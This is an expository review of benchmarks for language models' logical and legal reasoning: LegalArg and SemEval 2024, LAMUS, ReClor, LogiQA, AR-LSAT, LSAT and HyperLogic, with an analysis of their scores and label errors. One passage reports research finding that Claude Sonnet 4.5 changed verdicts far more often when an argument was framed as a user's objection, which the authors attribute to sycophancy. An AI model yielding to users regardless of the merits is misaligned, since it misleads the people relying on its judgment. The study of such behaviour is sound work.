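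Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step, so the proofs it accepts from frontier systems show that these systems can produce valid arguments far longer and harder than any syllogism. GPT-4o and o1-preview are older models, and their low scores on DivLogicEval aren't evidence of a limit on what AI can do now.

A finished proof is still different evidence from a test score, which is an average over questions that the model usually gets one chance to answer. The proof is the best result of a search, and the faulty drafts before it don't count against it. A system that makes many invalid inferences can still find a correct proof if it can reliably discard the bad ones, but there is no program like Lean for checking a chatbot's opinion of a newspaper column.

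Mathematics also lacks much of what makes everyday argument difficult, because its terms have fixed definitions and a Lean proof has to make its assumptions explicit. In an argument about school uniforms, the reader first has to work out what the speaker is assuming and whether "discipline" means the same thing each time it appears. A model could show belief bias at this step, perhaps by supplying a plausible missing premise for a conclusion it favours and an absurd one for a conclusion it doesn't. The syllogism tests would miss this, because they state every premise and require the model to judge only the form.

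## Can a model tell a correct legal argument from a wrong one?

A syllogism test gives the model exactly the premises it needs. A law student answering an exam question also receives facts and rules, but has to work out which rules matter and how they apply. Researchers have built two different kinds of legal argument test. In one, a model decides whether a proposed answer to a legal question is correct. In the other, it labels each sentence of a court's judgment by its role, such as stating a fact or a rule. A model could do well on the second without being able to do the first, because it can label a sentence as a conclusion without judging whether the conclusion is correct.

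### A textbook question, one answer at a time

LegalArg is a test of the first kind. Each item pairs a textbook question with one proposed answer. *The Legal Argument Reasoning Task in Civil Procedure* (Bongard, Held and Habernal, 2022) took the questions from Joseph Glannon's guide to civil procedure, the rules that courts follow in lawsuits. Each question has three to five possible answers and comes with an introduction to its topic.

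Glannon tends to put harder questions at the end of a chapter. The researchers therefore used roughly the first 80% of each chapter for training, the next 10% for development and the last 10% for testing. For the 2024 competition, Held and Habernal removed a chapter they had included by mistake, which left 666 training, 84 development and 98 test items.

In one question, Yasuda, from Oregon, sues Boyle, from Idaho, in an Oregon state court. Before her reply is due, Boyle moves the case to a federal court, a step called removal. She then objects that the court lacks personal jurisdiction, or power over her as a defendant. The model has to judge what happens to this objection.

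Glannon's introduction gives two rules. A defendant who removes a case to federal court does not give up, or "waive", the right to object. And a federal court generally has power over the same defendants as the courts of the state it sits in.

According to answer C, Boyle has not waived her objection, but it will fail because federal courts have power over more defendants than state courts do. C is right about the waiver, but its reason for why the objection will fail contradicts the second rule, so the official label is "incorrect". According to answer D, which is correct, she has not waived the objection, and the court should dismiss the case if it has no personal jurisdiction over her in Oregon. The model doesn't need to work out whether Oregon's courts have jurisdiction, because D covers only what should happen if they don't.

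Other questions require the reader to combine the rules with dates. In one, Carson sues Herrera for breach of contract in July 2006, a week before a three-year time limit runs out. A year later, he asks to add a claim about the same dispute under a consumer law with a two-year limit. A court may treat a late claim as if the plaintiff had made it on the date of the original lawsuit. But that would not save Carson's claim, because almost three years had passed when he first sued.

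Bongard and colleagues fine-tuned Legal-BERT, a small model trained on legal text, and tested it on this question. The model accepted all four answers, although they conflict on whether the new claim counts from the original date. Its best macro F1 on an earlier test set of 91 items was 65.7, compared with 46.7 for random guessing.

### The 2024 competition

GPT-4 raised the best score to 82.3 two years later. The winning team, HW-TSC, had it output a confidence level with its answers and combined three runs. The table below shows selected entries. Readers can work out the last two columns from the published scores, because only one combination of right and wrong answers fits both scores for each entry.

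| Entry | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted (of 25) | Wrong answers rejected (of 73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HW-TSC (1st) | 82.3 | 86.7% | 18 | 67 |
| MAINDZ (2nd) | 77.5 | 82.7% | 17 | 64 |
| SU-FMI (3rd) | 77.3 | 83.7% | 15 | 67 |
| UC Santa Cruz (7th) | 66.0 | 74.5% | 12 | 61 |
| Always "incorrect" | 42.7 | 74.5% | 0 | 73 |

HW-TSC, in first place, got four more items right than MAINDZ, in second. At best, HW-TSC got right every item that MAINDZ did, plus four more. Even that would be weak evidence of a real difference, because a fair coin lands the same way four times in a row one time in eight. MAINDZ got one fewer item right than SU-FMI but ranked above it because it accepted two more of the correct answers. Correct answers are rarer than wrong ones, so each counts for more in macro F1.

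The winner accepted 18 of the 25 correct answers, or 72%, but with so few correct answers to test it on, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 86%.

On average, the entries accepted only 48.8% of the correct answers and rejected 76.3% of the wrong ones. Held and Habernal attribute this gap to the much larger number of wrong answers in the data. But these averages imply that the entries accepted about 30% of all items, slightly more than the 26% that were correct, so excessive caution cannot be the main problem. Only about four in ten of the answers they accepted were correct.

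One common mistake was to accept a right conclusion with a wrong reason. Schumacher and Rios (2024), in *Team UTSA-NLP at SemEval 2024 Task 5*, examined the twelve errors their GPT-4 system made on the development set, and most were wrong answers that it had accepted. They illustrate the pattern with a skateboarder who splits his head open and a proposed answer that he should go to hospital because he likes doing kick-flips so much. He should go to hospital, but not for that reason. Answer C in Boyle's case also has a correct first half and a faulty explanation. Spotting such errors is central to critical thinking because it means checking whether the reason supports the conclusion, not just whether the conclusion is true.

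Three of the other errors were on the same question, which had an unusually long introduction. GPT-4 seems to have matched the answers to something in the introduction without considering the particular case in the question.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the more recent scores from Ryu and colleagues cover only small models, so these results reveal little about current frontier models. The best of the small models reached 65.4 without extra training, about the same as the fine-tuned Legal-BERT of 2022. Bongard and colleagues left measuring human performance for later work, so nobody knows whether a typical law student would score above or below 82.3. Held and Habernal also acknowledge that some of Glannon's answers are debatable or may be out of date.

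### Why multiple choice makes the task easier

HW-TSC restored the textbook's original format, giving GPT-4 all the answers to a question and having it choose one. *NLP at UC Santa Cruz at SemEval-2024 Task 5* (Pahilajani, Jain and Trivedi, 2024) compared this format with judging one answer at a time, using prompts with two solved examples. Showing the answers together raised GPT-4's macro F1 from 68.8 to 71.7 and GPT-3.5's from 48.6 to 62.2.

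Seeing all the answers lets a model compare them and eliminate the weaker ones. It also prevents the model from accepting several answers that contradict each other, as Legal-BERT did in Carson's case. This second benefit requires no knowledge of law. If a question has four answers, picking one at random labels 62.5% of them correctly on average, while tossing a coin for each answer labels 50% correctly. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 23.5 points, so about half of the gain could have come from this effect. The effect doesn't explain most of the gain in macro F1, because random picking scores 50 on that measure, only about three points more than coin tossing.

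The two prompts also differed in wording. The multiple-choice prompt asked for an explanation and told the model to choose "None of the Above" unless it was very confident, which may account for some of the improvement.

Held and Habernal had separated the answers partly to stop models from using elimination. They allowed teams to recombine them, but wrote that doing so "undermines the idea of the task". Their objection is reasonable if the task is meant to test whether a model can judge an argument on its own merits, as a lawyer must when reading an opponent's brief. But Glannon wrote the answers as a set, and the best one in a set may not look entirely right by itself. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) keeps 175 questions from the same book in their original format and describes the task as choosing the "most correct" option. Both formats are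 useful, but they measure somewhat different abilities, and the competition ranked entries using either format together. SU-FMI's third place shows that a team could do nearly as well without recombining the answers.

### Questions that appear in two datasets

Held and Habernal divided the data by answer, so a question could have one answer in the development set and another in the test set. This affects about 27 of the 98 test items. Anyone who has the development labels can use them to help predict the test labels for these items. If the correct answer to a question is in the development set, the one in the test set must be wrong. If all the question's answers in the development set are wrong, the one in the test set is more likely to be correct.

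Pahilajani and colleagues turned this into a rule and applied it to their models' answers. The rule corrected a net two answers for each model, raising macro F1 from 71.7 to 74.7 for GPT-4 and from 63.3 to 66.0 for a fine-tuned Legal-BERT. The Legal-BERT version was their official entry, so part of its score came from the rule rather than the model's own answers.

The evidence of a leak is weak for the competition as a whole. The entries accepted 53.6% of the correct answers among the affected items and 46.5% among the rest, but these groups contained only 8 and 17 correct answers. The entries rejected wrong answers at almost the same rate in both groups. Many teams prompted their models without training them on the development set, which would have limited the effect of a leak.

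Even so, removing the affected items changes the winner. On the remaining 71, SU-FMI comes first with a macro F1 of 81.4, two items ahead of HW-TSC and MAINDZ, which tie for second at 78.3. HW-TSC got 25 of the 27 affected items right, but this doesn't show that it benefited from a leak. SU-FMI did worse on these items than on the rest, getting only 20 right. A leak could not have lowered its score, so differences of this size can arise from chance or from how hard the items are.

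Schumacher and Rios found a similar overlap between the training and development sets. They give this overlap as one reason their system scored 81.0 on the development set but only 73.2 on the test set. Another reason they give is that they tried many combinations of prompts and kept the one that did best on the development set.

### Labelling the sentences of a judgment

In the second kind of test, a model classifies sentences from real judgments by what they contribute to the court's reasoning. Much of the earlier work used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, including two annotated collections, ECHR-AM and LAM:ECHR. Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026), in *LAMUS*, set out to provide a similar collection for American courts. They used six labels, which the table below illustrates with invented sentences about Boyle's case. The last column shows how well a fine-tuned LegalBERT recognised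 each label in real judgments.

| Label | Invented example | LegalBERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Boyle removed the case ten days after Yasuda sued. | 92 |
| Issue | We must decide whether she waived her objection. | 78 |
| Rule, law or holding | Removal does not waive an objection to jurisdiction. | 46 |
| Analysis | Her reply was not yet due, so she had missed no chance to object. | 61 |
| Conclusion | Her objection stands. | 71 |
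| Other | We thank both parties for their briefs. | 51 |

If the judge had written "Her objection fails" instead, the label would still be "conclusion". The test measures whether a model can follow the structure of a judgment. That skill would help the model find and reconstruct arguments, but the test doesn't require the model to evaluate them.

Wang and colleagues tested models on sentences from Texas criminal appeals. About 62% of these are facts, so the constant baseline is 62%.

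| Model | No examples | Solved examples | Chain-of-thought | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 65.4% | 45.8% | 75.9% | 85.3% |
| SaulLM-54B (legal) | 67.4% | 64.8% | 72.8% | – |
| law-LLM (legal) | 60.1% | 31.7% | 28.8% | – |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 56.1% | 49.3% | 54.1% | – |
| SaulLM-7B (legal) | 52.1% | 21.6% | 38.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | – |
| LegalBERT (legal) | – | – | – | 81.3% |

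Only five of the 18 results from prompting beat the constant baseline. Training on legal text did not guarantee success, since LLaMA-3-8B, a general model, did better with chain-of-thought prompting than SaulLM-54B, a far larger model specialised in law. Solved examples lowered the accuracy of every model except Gemini. In a further experiment, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy fell from 67.2% with no examples to 53.9% with 100. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples lowered accuracy because they came from general legal situations and did not match the language of Texas criminal courts.

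Gemini's result is almost certainly a technical failure. Its 5.4% matches the share of test sentences labelled "other" (35 of 647), so the software may have recorded "other" whenever it could not read Gemini's reply. Wang and colleagues mention problems reading the replies. They also blame limited model capacity, but this result is not evidence of that.

Fine-tuning gave the best results, although the 85.3% accuracy is probably a slight overestimate because it comes from the best of 36 training settings, apparently compared on the same test sentences. Despite its high accuracy, LegalBERT did worse on the sentences that matter most to an argument. It identified 94% of the facts but only about 61% of all other sentences, and just 32% of the rules.

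Wang and colleagues estimate that 785 of the 4,042 human labels (19.4%) were wrong before their corrections. They checked by hand the 1,058 labels that GPT-4 flagged as suspicious and found 273 wrong, so by their estimate GPT-4 missed about two-thirds of the errors. Some sentences also fit more than one label. According to the guidelines, an annotator could read a statement of a rule as a fact, since it is a fact that the law contains that rule.

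The researchers then used a larger model, LLaMA-3-70B, to label 2.9 million sentences from US Supreme Court opinions. Two experts independently labelled 600 of these, with equal numbers of each label. They agreed with each other on 87.3% of the sentences (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85) and with the model on an average of 89.2%. This is good evidence that the model can label sentences about as consistently as a person, at least when the sample has equal numbers of each label.

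### When there is no agreed right answer

Glannon's questions have official answers, but even senior judges disagree about many real disputes. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis studied how models decide such cases, using 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides. Another set of 20 model versions, grouped into ten pairs of models or settings, acted as judges. These included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and decided who should win.

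Since the advocates argued both sides of every case, a judge who looked only at the merits should let each of them win about half the time. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability as

persuadability = |wins of A − wins of B| / (2 × number of trials)

If advocate A wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. It ranges from 0, when both win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

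All the judges were persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. Chance accounts for part of this, because the formula counts a lead by either advocate. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would still average about 0.04. The strongest advocate beat the weakest much more often, in 63% to 91% of trials.

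Some persuadability is desirable, since a judge who cannot be moved by a good argument gives neither side a fair hearing. Low measured persuadability can also mean that the judge cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable judge, but when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, it changed its decision in 58% of trials. It also changed its original verdict 82% of the time after reading only an argument for the other side. Its decisions between two competing arguments seem to have been largely random.

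The larger commercial models changed their decisions less often when the order of the arguments was reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 16% to 18% of trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had replaced Gemini 3 Pro by then, in 11%. The order may have had no effect on Gemini. Without any arguments, it gave its usual verdict about 90% of the time, and that much random variation would make two runs disagree in roughly 10% to 18% of trials. Claude gave its usual verdict 95% to 97% of the time without arguments, so the order probably did affect some of its decisions.

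Claude also changed its verdict much more often in conversation. When Sonnet 4.5, using its larger reasoning budget, was given the facts and an argument against its original verdict, it changed its verdict in 11% of trials. When the prompt also included the original verdict, so that the argument looked like a user's objection, it did so in 55%. The argument was the same in both cases, so its quality cannot explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

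Some evidence suggests that legal content matters as well as presentation. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o argue against itself and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. That side won 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the judge. With GPT-5.1 as the advocate, it won only 51% to 59% of the time, perhaps because GPT-5.1 already produced most of those arguments without the summary.

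It is harder to tell whether the judges favoured the better arguments, because the two law graduates who compared the advocates' work agreed on only 56% of pairs. Their kappa was 0.12, which is not clearly better than guessing. The experts who labelled Supreme Court sentences had a kappa of 0.85. Legally trained readers can largely agree on which sentence states the rule and which states the conclusion, but still disagree about which argument would persuade a court.

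## How well do models do on exam questions in logical reasoning?

Legal experts often disagree about which argument is more persuasive. Writers of entrance exams have to avoid such disagreements, so they aim for questions with only one defensible answer. Researchers have turned such questions into three widely used tests for language models.

| Dataset | Source | Questions | Options | Best model at publication | People |
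|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor (2020) | GMAT and LSAT | 6,138 | 4 | 65.1% | 63.0% |
| LogiQA (2020) | Chinese civil service exam | 8,678 | 4 | 35.3% | 86.0% |
| AR-LSAT (2021) | LSAT "logic games", 1991 to 2016 | 2,046 | 5 | 30.9% | 59.7% |

The human scores come from small groups of students and are a poor measure of what well-prepared candidates can achieve. For ReClor, ten graduate students answered ten questions each. Their average has a margin of error of about 9.5 points, so the best model's two-point lead is too small to show that it outperformed them. The AR-LSAT score comes from ten undergraduates who had never trained for the LSAT.

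### A question solved by elimination

Yu and colleagues took 91% of ReClor's questions from real exams and the rest from practice exams. The originals had five options, but the researchers deleted one wrong option at random from each question to comply with copyright law. Here is an invented question of the same kind:

*Last winter, a town began gritting its cycle paths before dawn instead of at midday. The local hospital treated half as many cyclists for falls as it had the winter before. Gritting before dawn must therefore have made the paths safer. Which of the following, if true, most weakens the argument?*

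- A. A few cyclists fell on paths that the town had gritted before dawn.
- B. Gritting before dawn costs the town more than gritting at midday.
- C. In both winters, the hospital treated more pedestrians than cyclists for falls.
- D. Because of a bridge closure, far fewer people cycled last winter than the winter before.

The argument infers from fewer injuries that the paths were safer, which assumes that about as many people cycled in both winters. Option A does little to weaken it, because safer paths need not prevent every fall. B is about cost, not safety. C compares pedestrians with cyclists rather than one winter with the other. D undermines the assumption, since fewer cyclists would have fewer falls even if the paths were as slippery as before. This removes the main reason for believing that the paths were safer, though it doesn't prove that they weren't.

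Yu and colleagues sorted the test questions into 17 types. Besides finding flaws, finding assumptions and weakening arguments, common tasks include strengthening an argument (9.4%) and explaining a puzzling situation (8.4%). The argument in one flaw question is that we have a basis for criticising laws if their purpose is to make people happy, so we have none if that isn't their purpose. But people might have other grounds for criticising laws, so the correct answer is that the argument mistakes a sufficient condition for a necessary one.

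### Civil service questions and logic games

*LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) started with 13,918 questions from China's national civil service exam. The team removed duplicates and questions that relied on pictures or tables, and had the rest translated into English. The questions mainly test deduction with words such as "all", "if", "only if", "or" and "and". In one, the test-taker has to find the missing premise of an argument. The given premise is that no one living in dormitory area A is a textile worker, and the conclusion is that some employees in workshop B do not live in area A. The missing premise is that some textile workers work in workshop B. LogiQA 2.0 is a later revision with a larger test set.

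AR-LSAT contains the LSAT's analytical reasoning questions, better known as logic games. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *AR-LSAT*, give an example with seven directors, A to G, who each serve on committee X or committee Y. The rules are:

1. If A is on X, B is on Y.
2. If C is on X, D and E are on Y.
3. F and G are on different committees.
4. A and E are on different committees.
5. If G is on X, so is B.

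The question is what could be true if D and F are both on X. C must then be on Y, because putting C on X would force D onto Y. G must also be on Y, because F is on X. This eliminates three of the five options, which put C or G on X. Another option puts A and E on the same committee, which breaks rule 4. The remaining option, that C and E are both on Y, works if A is on X and B is on Y.

In just over half of the test questions, the reader has to decide what could or must be true or false under the given rules, rather than judge how much a new fact matters, as in the cycling question.

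### Answering without reading the passage

Yu and colleagues suspected that wording alone gave away some of ReClor's answers, so they trained five small models, including GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on the answer options without the passage or the question. These models averaged 42% to 43% on the test set, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

They then trained each of these models four times, from different random starting points, and used the results to divide the 1,000 test questions. A question went into the EASY part if any model answered it correctly all four times. The EASY part has 440 questions, and the HARD part has the other 560. A guesser would get about four questions in 1,000 right all four times, so luck across all the models can account for only about 20 of the EASY questions.

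The table shows how people and larger models did on the two parts. RACE is a collection of nearly 98,000 questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils.

| Model or group | What it saw | All | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Options only | 43.2% | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT (the original 2018 model) | Everything | 45.4% | 73.0% | 23.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | Everything | 55.6% | 75.5% | 40.0% |
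| RoBERTa-large, trained first on RACE | Everything | 65.1% | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| Graduate students (100 questions) | Everything | 63.0% | 57.1% | 67.2% |

RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose by 6 points on EASY and 17.5 on HARD when it was given the passage and the question. The model made some use of the text, but on EASY it did nearly as well without it.

Yu and colleagues removed from HARD every question that the options-only models reliably got right. In many of the remaining questions, the usual cues probably favour a wrong option, which would explain why RoBERTa-large scored below chance on HARD when it saw only the options. The early models' HARD scores therefore reflect how well they resist misleading cues as well as how well they reason.

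"EASY" also describes only how hard the questions are for models. The students' percentages correspond to 24 right answers out of 42 on EASY and 39 out of 58 on HARD. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that people found the EASY questions easier.

Yu and colleagues kept the test answers private and set up a public server to mark submissions. Many researchers instead report results on the 500 development questions, whose answers are public. Ryu and colleagues' test set, for example, has 500 items. The development questions aren't divided into EASY and HARD parts. They may also be easier than the test questions, since every model that Yu and colleagues trained on the full questions scored higher on them, by up to 8.4 points. Comparing a development score with the students' 63.0% is therefore misleading, because the students answered test questions.

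### How researchers train models for these questions

The early models did not write their answers. A program joined the passage and question to each option in turn, and the model gave each combination a score. The program then turned the scores into probabilities:

P(option i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of option i, and the sum covers all the options. If four options score 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%, and the program picks the first. The method always produces one answer, even if the model gives all the options low scores.

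Newer models usually read all the options together and generate the letter of their answer, often after written reasoning. Researchers can fine-tune these models on the correct letter alone, as Ryu and colleagues did, or on the letter and a worked solution.

Researchers can also create extra training examples by changing the logical form of a statement. *From LSAT* (2021) shows how to turn an exam passage into symbols. In its example, people without keyboarding skills cannot use a computer, and people who cannot use a computer cannot write an essay with a word processor. If α stands for having keyboarding skills, β for being able to use a computer and γ for being able to write the essay with a word processor, the passage becomes ¬α → ¬β and ¬β → ¬γ, where ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". It follows that anyone who can write the essay this way has keyboarding skills (γ → α), but not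 that everyone with keyboarding skills can write it (α → γ). A program can use the first conclusion as a valid example and the second as an invalid one.

Li (2025), in *LFC-DA*, made this process more systematic. A parser turns simple sentences into formulas, and a search program repeatedly applies logical rules to find new formulas. Some rules are deliberately wrong, such as reversing an "if" statement, and any chain that uses one counts as invalid. GPT-4 and DeepSeek then turn the formulas into ordinary sentences in different styles. From nine statements, Li produced about 8,000 training pairs, half of them valid.

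RoBERTa-large first learned to tell the valid pairs from the invalid ones, using this loss, which training tries to make small:

loss = −Σ log [exp(h₊) / (exp(h₊) + exp(h₋))]

h₊ is the model's score for a valid pair and h₋ is its score for an invalid one. The loss for a comparison is 0.69 if the scores are equal and falls to 0.13 if the valid pair scores two points higher. After this stage, Li fine-tuned the model on the exam questions as usual.

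| Training before the exam questions | ReClor test | EASY | HARD | LogiQA test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 74.8% | 37.9% | 35.4% |
| LReasoner (an earlier method of this kind) | 57.9% | 76.1% | 43.6% | 36.7% |
| LFC-DA | 59.7% | 75.5% | 47.1% | 40.1% |

Nearly all of LFC-DA's gain on ReClor came from the HARD part, which fits the idea that the model learned some logic rather than just getting better at using cues. But Li trained with only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. The lead over LReasoner on ReClor is only 18 questions out of 1,000 and could easily be chance.

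LFC-DA raised the model's HARD score by 9 points, but Yu and colleagues had earlier raised the same model's score by 14 points by first training it on RACE, a set of ordinary reading comprehension questions. Training on RACE did not help on LogiQA, where RoBERTa scored 35.1% with it and 35.3% without it.

### From near-chance scores to perfect ones

In 2020 and 2021, the best models were far behind people on LogiQA and AR-LSAT. RoBERTa scored 55% on LogiQA's questions about categories but only 17% to 23% on the other types, below the 25% expected from guessing. On AR-LSAT, it scored 23.1%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

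Zhong and colleagues did somewhat better on AR-LSAT, but still scored only 30.9%. Their system extracted the people, positions and rules from each question and turned each rule into a function such as "Before(Ginny, Fernando)". It then searched for all the arrangements that obeyed the rules and checked the answer options against them. The most common cause of error was that the system had only about 20 kinds of function, and many rules, such as one requiring every crew member to do at least one task, did not fit any of them.

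Large chatbots then made task-specific training less necessary. Chung and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 scored 51.9% on LogiQA 2.0 and 57.3% on ReClor, about the same as the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored on ReClor in 2020. On the full LSAT, GPT-3.5 scored 149 out of 180, better than about 40% of human candidates, and GPT-4 scored 163, better than about 88%.

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, closed most of the remaining gap. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight of them on the April 2025 LSAT and ten earlier tests. The table shows their accuracy on the logical reasoning questions, the LSAT questions most like ReClor's, when the prompt simply asked for the answer.

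| Model | April 2025 test (50 questions) | Ten earlier tests (633 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 92% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 46% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 54% | 54.0% |

Kimi K2 Thinking also got all 27 reading comprehension questions right on the April 2025 test, which gave it a perfect score. DeepSeek-R1 did the same with two other prompts. The median LSAT score of students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174 out of 180. None of the models could have seen the test in training, because their training data ended before its release.

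A model that gets a perfect score can still make mistakes. Kimi got 97.2% of the questions across the ten earlier tests right. At that rate, it would answer all 77 questions of a new test correctly about 11% of the time (0.972⁷⁷). With another prompt, it got three of the April 2025 questions wrong.

Rewording the prompt, shuffling the options and taking a majority vote over five answers made no meaningful difference to the results. Turning off the reasoning phase, which was possible only for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, mostly on logical reasoning. The models still got most questions right without it.

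Copying the format of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning isn't enough to do well on logical reasoning questions. The two smallest models were trained to imitate its written reasoning and write in the same style, but they get only about half the questions right. On one question about an argument's necessary assumption, DeepSeek-R1 found the gap between the premises and the conclusion, but the 7-billion-parameter model missed it and reasoned its way to an irrelevant option.

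Ku also graded models' written reasoning against the LSAT's official explanations. For each of the five options, a model could earn one point for judging it correctly and another for giving the official reason. Models earned 89% of the points on average when they chose the right answer and 47% when they chose a wrong one. So models that answered correctly usually also gave good reasons for rejecting the other options.

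### Do leading models still struggle?

Some papers from 2026 still describe logical reasoning as a weakness of language models. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, begin by saying that language models "still struggle with multi-step logical reasoning". Their main experiments use models with roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters, some several years old. They also limit each reply to 1,024 tokens and count unfinished answers as wrong. The statement is fair for those models under those conditions, but it doesn't describe the leading models.

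The same claim about ReClor would be hard to reconcile with the LSAT results. ReClor uses the same kind of question with one fewer answer option, so a model that gets 98% or 99% of LSAT logical reasoning questions right should do about as well on it. Most ReClor scores are for older or smaller models, and the claim may still hold for those. The models Ku tested date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

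Models also score close to the maximum on several other logic tests. *HyperLogic* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University and Tencent, compares three frontier models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) on 200 questions from each of seven older tests. All three scored between 98.5% and 100% on ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles similar to the LSAT's logic games, which suggests that AR-LSAT would no longer be difficult either. They scored about 85% on FOLIO, which tests whether conclusions follow from short passages, and 77.5% to 80.5% on DivLogicEval, where o1-preview had scored 51.3%.

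*HyperLogic* therefore introduced harder questions in Chinese. Undergraduates with some training in logic wrote short puzzles, and AI agents made them longer and more complicated. The 195 items in the main set average nearly five linked questions each, and a model gets credit for an item only if it answers all of them correctly. The best of the seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 77.6% of the items right, and the weakest got 44.6%. The strict scoring understates GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, since it answered 92.6% of the individual questions correctly. For most models, the most common error was missing possible arrangements, which suggests that they ruled out cases too early.

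A second set of 100 items has too many possible arrangements to check by hand. No model got more than 16% of these right by answering directly, but when Claude Opus 5 could write and run code, its score rose from 15.6% to 55.7%. This resembles the approach Zhong and colleagues took in 2021, except that the model now writes the rules as code itself. Frontier models can still struggle with logic, but only on problems much larger than those in an entrance exam.

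In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 questions from each of the older datasets, ReClor and LogiQA, to train programs that predict whether a model's answer is right.

### Wrong answer keys and awkward translations

As models' scores approach 100%, errors in the official answers matter more. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a perfect reasoner will score about 95%, and a model that scores higher has probably copied some of the errors.

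Faulty labels may be limiting models' scores on FOLIO. *HyperLogic* cites an audit that found errors in 42.5% of FOLIO's translations into formal logic. Correcting the labels changed models' scores by 11 to 23 points. The three frontier models scored within 1.5 points of each other on FOLIO, as one would expect if they were losing points on the same mislabeled questions. To confirm this, researchers would have to check whether the models give the same answers where they are marked wrong.

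The LSAT's official answers look much more reliable. GPT-5's answers differed from them on only 6 of the 633 logical reasoning questions from the earlier tests. Some of those official answers could have been in its training data, but two models also matched the official answers to all 50 questions from April 2025. ReClor's LSAT questions should be similarly reliable, but Yu and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100% without measuring it, and they collected the questions from websites and books, which may contain copying errors.

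LogiQA's questions are less reliable. Three postgraduates answered the same 500 questions, with an average accuracy of 86%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have missed about one question in common (0.14³ × 500 ≈ 1.4). In fact, they all missed about 25 (5%). Some of these may just be very hard, but others probably have a faulty answer or unclear wording.

The official answer to one of Liu and colleagues' examples looks doubtful. The question defines children's products as products intended for play or use by children aged 12 or younger, and the task is to choose which of four options fits. The official answer is comic books suitable for children of around 10, but another option is milk powder for infants. The official answer is right only if feeding a baby milk powder doesn't count as use. Liu and colleagues call the age range the key to the question, but it doesn't rule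 out the milk powder.

Translation may have weakened other questions. In one, a country can raise its education "to a new stage" only if the government strengthens basic education, and it needs "a strong educational enterprise" to stand out among nations. The official answer is that standing out requires strengthening basic education. This follows only if the two quoted phrases mean the same thing, which may be clearer in the original Chinese.

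For people, however, the translation seems to have made the questions only slightly harder overall. Liu and colleagues employed five translators and three proofreaders, and report human accuracy of 88% on the Chinese version, two points higher than on the English one.

### Common sense as well as logic

Most of these questions also require some knowledge of the world. In the cycling question, the reader needs to know that fewer cyclists will usually have fewer falls. In one LogiQA question, Ms. Lin is David's friend and everyone who knows her comes from Shanghai, so the reader has to infer that David knows her. Logic games need the least outside knowledge, but Zhong and colleagues' system still failed on some of them because it lacked facts such as that 9:00 a.m. is in the morning.

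Chung and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer without any logical reasoning, to test how much logic the questions require. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA 2.0, but fell by 3.6 points on DivLogicEval, where common sense helps little. They conclude that other kinds of reasoning and background knowledge contribute substantially to scores on ReClor and LogiQA 2.0.

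The experiment only weakly supports this. The gains are small enough to be due to chance, and nobody can tell whether GPT-3.5 followed the instruction. A model that reasons poorly may also lose little by not reasoning, even on questions that require logic. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 do better with reasoning turned on, which suggests that at least some LSAT questions require logic.

ReClor questions require common sense, so a ReClor score is hard to interpret as a measure of deduction. Logic games or generated puzzles are more suitable for that purpose. But common sense belongs in a test of how well models judge everyday arguments. Someone who hears that injuries fell by half after a change in gritting has to think of other possible causes, such as the bridge closure, which can't be deduced from the rules of logic.

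## How is an argument reconstructed so that a program can check it?

The argument about gritting cycle paths depended on the unstated assumption that about as many people cycled in both winters. Reconstructing an argument makes such assumptions explicit. If the resulting list of premises is precise enough, a program can check whether the conclusion follows.

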